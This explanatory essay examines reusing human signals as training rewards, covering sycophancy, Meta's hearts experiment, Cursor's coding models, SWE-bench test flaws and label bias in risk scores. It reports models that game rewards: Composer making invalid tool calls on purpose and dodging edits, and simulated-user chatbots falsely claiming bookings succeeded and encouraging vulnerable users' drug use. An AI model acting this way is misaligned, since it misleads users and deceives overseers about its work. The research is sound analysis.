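OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data, changes to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and other changes. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believed the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

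If user ratings are weighted heavily enough, training favours a flattering answer over a correction, even though the primary reward is still higher for the correction. The choice between the recipe and the insult in the section on recommenders can depend on the weights in the same way.

The ratings are a plausible cause, but OpenAI did not show that they were the only or main cause. To show that, it would have had to retrain the model with each change left out in turn and publish the results. It said that ratings can favour agreeable answers and that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so generally. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also described thumbs ratings as a normal part of how the company teaches its models, whereas the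 later account called them an additional signal in this update. These descriptions can both be true if OpenAI had used the ratings differently before.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and in an A/B test the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the required tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions.

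The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs ratings, which the new reward signal had trained the model to increase, so a good result partly reflected that training. Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model had a similar advantage when a hospital tested it against billing codes.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

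OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B test results are good. It also planned to let volunteers test models early, give users more control over the model's personality, and put more weight on long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not promise in either account to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. Measuring long-term satisfaction may not solve the problem, because people can keep returning to a model that flatters them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to return to the models that gave them.

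### A chatbot that learned to say goodbye

Meta's experiment with hearts gives clearer evidence of cause and effect than the GPT-4o update. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model that differed only in the weight given to hearts, then randomly assigned users to them, with at least a million prompts for each version.

| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
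| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gain is clear at the higher weight but uncertain at the lower one, where the 95% confidence interval is 7 to 187 extra hearts per million prompts. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

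Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to end conversations. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, because people often send a heart when a pleasant chat is ending. The model therefore learned to say goodbye. In one example it answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting, and in another it answered gibberish by repeatedly saying goodbye. This is causal Goodhart, as is padding an answer because good answers tend to be long.

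The reward model had passed a demanding test. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. However, none of those versions had been trained to earn hearts, and the test checked only whether the reward model predicted hearts, not how hearts related to helpfulness. The reward model continued to predict hearts, in that both new versions got more of them, but the relation between hearts and helpfulness changed.

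Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave them to a larger share of the chatbot's messages on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. When that share was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. But people who like a chatbot will send hearts and come back, so this doesn't show that getting users to send more hearts makes them stay.

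Some of the 16% loss could be a difference in taste, since the helpfulness score reflects the views of paid annotators, and Meta used hearts because annotators may not want what users want. A difference in taste doesn't explain the repeated goodbyes, which the researchers describe as reward hacking, meaning that the model raised its reward in ways that did not serve the purpose behind it. They found the lower weight a reasonable compromise.

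### Accepted and rejected code

Code should be a safer place to learn from users, since a programmer soon finds out whether it runs. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the code editor Cursor trains the model behind its suggestions. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

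0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore earns the most reward by making no suggestion whenever p is below 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79 and still accept about 30. They would get about as much useful code as before with fewer interruptions, because unwanted suggestions would fall from 70 to 49.

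Cursor later applied the idea to Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands for the programmer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that they can release a newly trained version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Whether an edit stays in the code is a better measure than whether someone accepted it, but bad code can stay if nobody reads it closely.

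Composer also found two ways to avoid bad scores. The developers had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make one on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. A filter meant to clean the data had become part of the objective. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Composer's other trick was to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because the reward did not penalise code it hadn't written. This would have sharply reduced the number of edits, but the developers noticed it in their monitoring and changed the reward. In both cases, an outcome with no penalty scored better than a probable failure. Cursor had deliberately given its suggestion model the same incentive, but that model was right to stay silent when a suggestion would probably fail.

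Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking riskier but also easier to catch, because people who are trying to get work done will object when the model cheats. This argument is reasonable for broken code but less reassuring for sycophancy, since a user who enjoys hearing that their business plan is brilliant has no reason to complain.

### Simulated users who could be manipulated

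In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained small language models on ratings from simulated users, which were also language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed. The simulated users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

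In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. The researchers made some users "gameable", meaning these users would reward the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It earned more reward this way than it would have by treating everyone the same.

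Such behaviour is hard to find with ordinary tests. The trained models often scored about the same as before on standard measures of sycophancy and toxicity, because those tests lack the cues that trigger the harmful answers. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but the booking chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking at all.

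The experiment shows what training can produce when some users reward harmful answers. Because the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond, it cannot show how many real users reward such answers. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority is enough to produce the same result.

### What ratings from real conversations reveal

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. They used a language model to flag conversations that could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory or dictating a message for the user to send to a partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

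Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or moral judgements in ways that went wrong, and often said they regretted it. Users seem to give lower ratings for harm mainly when they notice it before the conversation ends. However, the ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

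User feedback also contains information that developers would struggle to get elsewhere. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had two language models revise answers that real users had complained about. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it was shown the complaint, compared with 70% when it wasn't. The smaller model improved from 26% to 53% with the complaint. When only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, an automated judge preferred that revision only 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. Studies that rely on such judges may therefore undervalue feedback. These figures are approximate because another automated judge decided whether each problem had been fixed, and it agreed only weakly with human reviewers on the real conversations.

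Evidence from training is mixed. *WildReward* (2026) finds that reward models trained on ordinary conversations match or beat conventional ones, including some with far more parameters, on standard tests. Liu and colleagues find that using the content of complaints helped a model with short, simple questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Neither result shows whether the trained model became more sycophantic.

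### Do commissioned ratings favour agreement too?

Reuse does not seem to be the only cause of sycophancy, because preference data that developers collected for training can also reward it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied HH-RLHF, a set of choices that Anthropic paid crowdworkers to make between pairs of answers. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more polite, and estimated how each feature affected the workers' choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest features, which changed an answer's chance of being chosen by about 6 percentage points. The workers also favoured truthful answers.

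Training on such preferences had mixed effects. Some kinds of sycophancy increased as reinforcement learning on Claude 2 progressed. But two of the three kinds measured decreased when the researchers used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of several answers. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so the preference data cannot be the only cause.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing collection methods. They graded how strongly answers in three datasets endorsed what the user had claimed. In HH-RLHF, paid workers chose between answers. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public website vote between anonymous models to rank them, so training on those votes is a form of reuse. Community Alignment is a purpose-made dataset from annotators in five countries. The table shows, in percentage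 points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or personal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, the commissioned HH-RLHF data leans towards agreement slightly more than the reused votes do, and the widest gap is between the two commissioned datasets, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment. Much of the agreement is appropriate, since people should prefer an answer that confirms a valid claim. The case against reuse has much more support in the bottom row, which covers invalid moral or personal claims. Arena voters strongly favoured answers that went along with these claims, while Community Alignment's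 annotators slightly favoured answers that did not. But the datasets also contain different questions, answers and people, so the table cannot show which difference explains the results.

*Who's in Charge?* also tested a standard reward model for Claude, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers did not much change the rate of potentially disempowering ones. Raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings favoured potentially disempowering conversations, so the reward model seems to be the safer guide. However, the reward model was tested on 360 artificial prompts, while the ratings came from real conversations.

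Commissioned data also has weaknesses. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that workers who share the same conditions may make the same errors, which checking for agreement among them wouldn't reveal. Sycophancy can also arise without new training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a description of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.

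### Why a slight preference can matter

A small lean in the data can have a large effect once training optimises for it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this for the usual kind of reward model, which sets the difference between two answers' rewards equal to the log of the odds that people prefer one to the other. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's mistake to one that corrects it. If all agreeing answers get one reward and all corrections another, training multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by

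(0.6 / 0.4)^β = 1.5^β

where β measures how strongly training pursues the reward. A model that starts out agreeing with 20% of mistakes would agree with 27% at β = 1, 65% at β = 5 and 94% at β = 10. If 60% of raters preferred the correction instead, the same training would make the model less sycophantic. The formula is the same whether the raters are paid workers or users pressing a button.

Shapira and colleagues tested several public reward models on prompts in which the user stated or implied something false. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, agreeing answers scored higher on average than corrections. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. This is the same effect as in the earlier example of picking from 16 answers, where the outcome depended on how pleasantness and value were related.

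### What a clean comparison would require

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback favours sycophantic answers more when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They reason that people who share a misconception will favour answers that repeat it, and that someone who writes a mistaken prompt shares the mistake. The conjecture could explain much of the difference between datasets, but they have not tested it.

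If they are right, problems blamed on reusing data could instead come from having people judge answers to their own questions. Users who press thumbs-up nearly always do this. A company can hire other people to judge the answers, but it doesn't have to. As Williams and colleagues point out, the workers behind HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic commissioned, talked to the models themselves, so they were also judging answers to their own questions. Using separate judges doesn't completely remove the problem. When Sharma and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge answers to other people's misconceptions, the workers usually preferred a helpful correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot.

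An experiment could separate the two explanations by collecting four sets of labels on the same prompts and pairs of answers. Users would judge answers to their own prompts, either in passing during normal use or as a paid task with instructions. Other people would judge the same pairs under the same two conditions. All four groups would need to choose between two answers, because a thumbs-up on a single answer doesn't compare it with another. Chatbots already sometimes offer such choices, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes training on them after estimating how attentive each user is. The researchers would also have to request judgements from a random sample of users, since the few who volunteer a reaction may be unusual.

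They would then train one reward model on each set, optimise the same language model equally hard against each reward model, and have experts who supplied none of the labels check the resulting models' answers to prompts that contain mistakes. Comparing the labels alone would give an early indication at modest cost. If users chose the agreeable answer in 55% of pairs and independent judges in 50%, about 1,600 pairs per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

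## Can forum votes and software tests serve as rewards?

Chatbot ratings concern a chatbot's own answers, but developers also train models on records that people made about one another's work, such as votes on forum posts and tests for a colleague's code. Forums use votes to decide which comments to show first, and programmers use tests to find out when a change breaks something. Both are abundant, but the people who made them were not trying to grade an AI.

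### Votes as a first stage of training

Paid comparisons between answers are expensive, so Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, looked for a way to use fewer of them. They took a model already trained to predict text and trained it first on millions of public judgements, then on a small set of comparisons for a particular task, such as judging summaries.

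| Source | Text that counted as better | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites | The answer with the higher score | 5.8 million |
| Reddit | The comment with more upvotes | 1.1 million |
| Wikipedia | The page after an editor had undone suspected vandalism | 1.4 million |

For Stack Exchange, an answer's score was log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked the question had accepted the answer. Acceptance therefore counted for about as much as doubling the votes. An accepted answer with 7 upvotes scored 3 + 1 = 4, the same as an unaccepted answer with 15 upvotes, so the researchers would not have paired the two.

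The extra stage helped most when task-specific data was scarce. With 500 comparisons for the final task, it clearly improved models with more than about a billion parameters but did not seem to help smaller ones. The benefit to large models was smaller with 5,000 comparisons.

Askell and colleagues also found that a cruder use of the votes worked better. Training the model to label one text in each pair good and the other bad gave about 5 percentage points more accuracy on the final tasks than training it on the forum's rankings, again with 500 comparisons. They attribute this to the model having to partly unlearn the forum's detailed ranking when the next task requires a different one. The votes were useful here as preparation, but other data still determined what the finished model preferred.

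### How a Reddit score becomes a preference

Stanford researchers built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) from votes on Reddit comments. It has 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 forums, on subjects from cooking to law. A comment's score is 1 plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. Earlier comments have more time to collect votes, so the researchers kept a pair only when the later comment had the higher score.

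One pair of replies in the dataset responds to a cook who has to take apart about 10 pounds of raspberries, down to the seeds, and finds tweezers slow. One commenter suggests soaking the fruit in an enzyme. The other explains that raspberry stains fade, and hopes that "she" gets plenty of photos of her dress before they do. Suppose the stain reply appeared at 9:00 and has a score of 12, while the enzyme reply appeared at 9:40 and has a score of 30. The dataset would record the enzyme reply as preferred, because it scored higher despite having less time to collect votes. If the scores were reversed, the researchers would discard the pair, because the stain reply's 40-minute lead might explain its higher score.

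Now suppose the reply about stains came later and still won. The dataset would record it as the more helpful answer, although it is no use to someone with a bowl of raspberries and a pair of tweezers. Readers may simply have enjoyed it. The timing rule deals with one cause of misleading scores, but a vote still mixes in several other things:

- Reddit displays scores, and a high score attracts further upvotes.
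- Voters may reward a comment that is wrong. Most comments in SHP cite no source, and its creators warn that the preferred one is not necessarily more factual.
- Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from Western, English-speaking countries.
- Each forum has its own tastes. A model trained on cooking votes does badly at predicting votes about cars.

SHP includes only comments with a score of at least 2, so it contains few of the really bad answers that a reward model needs to recognise.

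A model trained on SHP picks the higher-scoring comment in 72% to 73% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The correct answers in this test are also based on votes, so the result does not show how well the model recognises helpful comments.

Researchers still use such data. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* adds data from Stack Exchange and has more than a million examples. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) tested a way of choosing training pairs on SHP and three synthetic datasets. Models trained on the chosen tenth of the data beat models trained on all of it in over 67.5% of cases. Much of the data therefore seems to add little, but this applies to the synthetic datasets as well as to the votes. None of these studies had paid judges and forum voters assess the same answers, so they cannot show whose judgments make the better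 reward.

### Tests that programmers wrote for one fix

On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, users report problems in posts called issues. A programmer who fixes one submits a patch (a set of changes to the code) in a pull request, usually with tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, turned 2,294 of these fixes into tasks for AI. The model sees the issue and the old code but not the tests, and it succeeds if its patch passes all of them. Developers also train models this way, rewarding them only when every test passes. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a standard recipe.

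The tests originally had a narrower job, which was to check one fix that their author had already seen. A small example shows how they can misjudge other solutions. Suppose a user reports that `average([])` crashes and asks for the function to handle empty lists. The maintainer decides that an empty list should give 0, and writes this test:

```python
def test_average():
    assert average([]) == 0
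    assert average([2, 4]) == 3
```

A model might write either of these patches:

```python
# Patch A
def average(xs):
    return sum(xs) // max(len(xs), 1)

# Patch B
def average(xs):
    if not xs:
        return None
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

Patch A passes, but it is wrong. The `//` operator rounds down, so `average([1, 2])` now returns 1 instead of 1.5. Patch B correctly averages every non-empty list and returns `None`, Python's usual value for a missing result, for an empty one. It fails because the test expects 0 for an empty list, a requirement that wasn't in the issue.

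Both errors occur in real projects. One task was to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-ABS* that 25 patches passed even though they would fail on a numeric password, because the test used a password that was already text. The opposite error occurs with the code checker Pylint, where a test imports a function called `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't mention that name, so a working patch that calls the function anything else fails.

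The original purpose of the tests explains both errors. A programmer checking a fix has little reason to allow for other designs or to guard against mistakes the fix doesn't make. Someone who knew only why the tests existed could have predicted these errors, which supports the view that reuse causes problems of its own.

### Rewarding resemblance to the old patch

Running tests requires a working copy of the project and all the software it depends on, which is hard to arrange for millions of old changes. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) avoided running tests by comparing the model's patch with the one the project had merged. A patch in the wrong format gets a reward of −1, and any other patch gets a reward from 0 to 1 based on how closely its text matches the merged patch.

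They used a standard Python tool for this, which doubles the number of matching characters and divides by the combined length of the two texts. Suppose the maintainer had fixed the earlier example with the line `return sum(xs) / len(xs) if xs else 0`. Applied to that line alone, the tool gives:

| Model's line | Correct? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| `return sum(xs) / len(xs) if xs else 1` | No | 0.97 |
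| `return sum(xs) / max(len(xs), 1)` | Yes | 0.72 |

The reward penalises a correct fix for looking different, and deducts very little for a one-character mistake that ruins the result. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may discourage the model from finding equivalent solutions.

The similarity reward still worked fairly well. The trained model solved 41.0% of the 500 human-screened tasks in SWE-bench Verified, then the best result for a model of its size. In a simpler trial, each model received the files that needed editing and made one attempt. The trained model fixed 34.8% of the problems, compared with 29.6% for a model trained to imitate worked solutions and 5.4% for the original model. Much of the improvement over the original came from formatting, since only 12.2% of the original model's edits were in a valid format. But formatting doesn't explain the lead over the imitation-trained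 model, which got the format right slightly more often. All of these solve rates were measured with software tests, not with the similarity score used as the reward.

The model learned less from a stricter version, which rewarded only exact copies of the historical patch. Hardly any attempts matched, so the average reward stayed near zero.

### How wrong are the benchmark scores?

OpenAI helped to create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company reports a second look at 138 of these, which one of its models had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

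- 35.5% had tests that insisted on particular details of the solution.
- 18.8% had tests for features that the task description left out.
- 5.1% had other problems.

OpenAI picked tasks that were hard for its model, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty.

The company also found that leading models had memorised some of the historical fixes, which can give them details that a task leaves out. For example, a Django test required a parameter called `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that Django had added it.

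OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision judged 27.4% of them broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. The best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks, more than the roughly 70% that are sound, so they must have passed some broken ones. Some of those have tests that are too easy, and in others a model may have guessed or remembered what the test required.

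Studies that look for wrong patches among those that pass the tests find that scores are also too high. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original programmer changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran each project's full set of tests, and 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then generated new tests to find patches that behaved differently from the human fix, and checked a sample by hand. Overall, they estimated that the scores of three coding tools were about 6 percentage points too high.

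Yu and colleagues had a language model write plausible but wrong patches, and then write tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches from the 30 leading systems, or about 20%. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. The number of weak tests found evidently depends on how thoroughly researchers search, since the new tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 251 of the 500 tasks, while an earlier project, *UTBoost* (2025), had found insufficient tests in only 26.

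### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

Even a patch that does what the issue asks may not be good enough to use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI patches without knowing who or what had written them. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares their decisions with the test results. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them, so METR adjusted the AI results for this strictness.

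After the adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Across all attempts, the acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test score. Some patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. The models had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and later ones may do better. In an earlier METR study, METR staff reviewed much larger changes, averaging over 500 lines instead of about 17, so the results are hard to compare.

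The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but the samples differ, and a test that would reject some correct solutions may also have rejected patches that were wrong.

### What flawed tests do to training

Those audits show that test scores can mislead people, but none of them involved training a model on better tests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, using SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks with the same kind of hidden tests. Two language models looked for requirements that a programmer could not have known from the issue or the code. To confirm such a requirement, a model had to write a reasonable alternative fix and show that the tests rejected it.

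Language models judged that 55% of 2,001 tasks had a test that rejected some correct fix. The true figure may be lower, because when two of the researchers checked 45 of the requirements the models had flagged, both agreed with the models on only 33.

Tasks whose tests rejected every attempt did the least damage. During training, the model makes eight attempts at each task, and training favours the attempts that earn more than the others in the group. If the tests reject all eight, every attempt gets the same reward and the model learns nothing. The harm comes from tests that reject only some correct fixes. In one task, the model had to add a warning about an outdated feature in pandas, a data analysis library. The issue didn't give any wording, but the hidden test required the maintainers' exact sentence. In one group, all eight attempts added a warning, but only the two that reproduced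 the sentence earned a reward. Four others failed on the wording alone, so training pushed the model towards guessing the sentence.

To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on different sets of 512 tasks, three times per set. The original and audited sets were about equally difficult. The table shows the average percentage of new tasks that each model solved.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
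|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, without tasks the starting model never solved | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited, with extra tests to catch wrong patches | 62.6 | 57.3 |

Auditing the tasks added 2.4 points on one benchmark and 2.7 on the other. Dropping the tasks that the model never solves, a common filter that takes much less work, gave no overall gain because it keeps tasks whose tests reject only some correct fixes. These results come from one fairly small model with three runs per set, and the scores of individual runs overlapped on each benchmark. They are still the most direct evidence here that errors in reused tests make a trained model worse.

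The results are less clear for wrong patches that pass, which made up about a quarter of all passing patches. The extra tests caught a quarter of these wrong patches, but the scores did not change detectably. This doesn't show that rewarding wrong patches is harmless, because the benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so a model that had learned to write fewer of them might not score higher. Zhang and colleagues also cite a study that did report a gain from stronger tests, though only from single training runs.

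### Tests can be repaired

The best argument for tests is that developers can rerun them, which they can't do with an old bill or vote. A developer who doubts a test can write a new solution and see whether the test grades it correctly, and anyone else can repeat the check. A test also gives a definite result, which flattery can't change. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) treats this kind of deterministic feedback as the basis for designing rewards in software.

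Strengthening tests is also cheap. Yu and colleagues put the cost at $4.98 per improved task. Some developers now check tests before training on them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an AI judge that lists what a task requires before it sees the hidden tests, then checks whether the tests enforce those requirements. But purpose-made tests have faults too. Yu and colleagues had to correct their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests were tied too closely to the historical fix.

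Improving the tests helps less with patches that work but are clumsy or hard to maintain. A reward model can score two passing patches differently. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with a reward model raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved by 3 percentage points over training with tests alone. That benchmark measures only whether patches pass the tests, so the result doesn't show whether maintainers would have merged more of them.

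## How can a mismatched label be found and corrected?

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began scoring calls to its child welfare hotline from 1 to 20. The scores came from a model that predicted whether the agency would remove the child from home within two years if it investigated. In a test on held-out cases, the agency had removed 50% of the Black children with the top score and 30% of the White children with that score. In *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) took this as a sign that the model overestimated the risk for White children relative to Black children. They considered recalibrating the scores within each group.

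Recalibration would help if the model was missing real danger to Black children. But if social workers remove Black children more readily than White children in the same danger, recalibration would copy this difference into the scores. Checking the scores against removal decisions can't distinguish between these explanations, because the decisions themselves may be biased. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) shows that this problem is general. Under certain assumptions, a model that treats groups equally when judged by a biased proxy label must treat them unequally when judged by the target outcome. Finding the fault therefore requires information from outside the label, such as expert judgement, another record or an estimate of how large the error might be.

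### Checks that need little new data

The easiest check is a thought experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues call the oracle test. The evaluator imagines an oracle that knows for certain whether the agency will remove each child, then considers which concerns about the model would remain. In Allegheny County, several would. Removal might track maltreatment more closely for some racial groups than for others. The agency also could not learn from a perfect forecast why a child was at risk, whether help could prevent the removal, or which services the family needed. When the researchers rebuilt the model, its AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.80, but all of these concerns would remain even at an AUROC of 1.

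The oracle test takes only a meeting, but it finds only the problems that someone at the meeting thinks of, and it doesn't measure them.

Outcome cross-validation is a quantitative check for mismatched labels. Guerdan and colleagues describe it as training a model on one proxy label and then testing it against other records that experts consider reasonable proxies for the same target. A child welfare agency, for example, might also have records of whether investigators confirmed the allegation, whether anyone called again and whether the child went to hospital. The comparison of medical costs with chronic conditions was a check of this kind.

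The main danger is that several records can share a fault. Arrests and convictions both depend on where police patrol, so a model could predict both well and still be a poor guide to crime. Mhasawade and colleagues show that, to reveal unfairness, a second label must depend on a person's group only through the target outcome. Hospital records of injuries would meet this condition if equally injured children of every race were equally likely to get treatment and a correct diagnosis. If Black and White children with the same score then had different recorded injury rates, their true risks would have to differ. Equal rates would be weaker evidence, since a noisy record can hide a real difference.

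When no second record exists, builders can still ask how wrong the label would have to be to overturn a conclusion. This is sensitivity analysis. Suppose that police re-arrest 40% of defendants in group A and 30% in group B among people with the same risk score, and an auditor concludes that the score exaggerates the risk from group B. Let q be the share of reoffenders whom police arrest, and assume that police arrest nobody else. The true reoffending rates are then

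40% / q_A and 30% / q_B

These are equal when q_B is 0.75 times q_A. If the ratio is lower, group B is the riskier group and the auditor's conclusion is wrong. Errors of this size are realistic. In the FBI data described earlier, the arrest rate for Black offenders was 0.75 times the rate for White offenders in simple assaults and 0.53 times in robberies.

A sensitivity analysis shows how precise an estimate of the true ratio has to be, though it doesn't provide that estimate. Guerdan and colleagues cite a framework that does this for fairness comparisons and call for methods that handle several sources of error at once. In this example, the auditor would also have to consider defendants whom judges never released.

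### Testing what else the model predicts

A model trained on a proxy label may be predicting something its builders would never have chosen, such as race. Some correlation with race doesn't prove this, because race may be related to the target outcome as well. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a statistical test of whether a model predicts its permitted outcomes better than an impermissible one. It has four steps:

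1. Choose one or more permitted outcomes, which are reasonable proxies for the target, and an impermissible outcome.
2. Calibrate the model separately for each outcome. Using some of the held-out cases, fit a curve that converts the model's score into a probability of that outcome.
3. Use these probabilities to calculate the loss on every outcome for each of the remaining people.
4. Test whether the loss on the impermissible outcome tends to be higher. With one permitted outcome, the test uses the difference between each person's two losses. With several, it ranks each person's losses and compares the average rank of the impermissible outcome with the ranks that random shuffling would produce.

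Suppose the second step gives a student a 60% chance of above-median grades and a 97% chance of being White, and both turn out to be true. The log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so it is 0.51 for grades and 0.03 for race. For this student, the score predicts race better than it predicts grades.

The test assumes that the model predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as a permitted one. Only strong evidence against this assumption establishes discriminant validity. Any other result is inconclusive, because the model may lack discriminant validity or the sample may be too small to show it.

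Coston applied the test to a model that used law school applicants' admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The permitted outcomes were first-year grades, cumulative grades and passing the bar exam. The AUROC figures come from the same model.

| Outcome | Status | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First-year grades | Permitted | 0.63 |
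| Cumulative grades | Permitted | 0.65 |
| Passing the bar exam | Permitted | 0.76 |
| Gender | Impermissible | 0.50 |
| Race (White or not) | Impermissible | 0.89 |

The test established discriminant validity for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of students and the best-predicted for only 2.4%. It did not establish it for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students. A second model, trained to keep an adversary model from predicting race, also failed the test for race. Both models would have passed without the calibration step. Their raw scores predicted an outcome that half of students achieve, so they looked like poor predictions of race in a dataset that was 93% White, regardless of how much information about race they contained.

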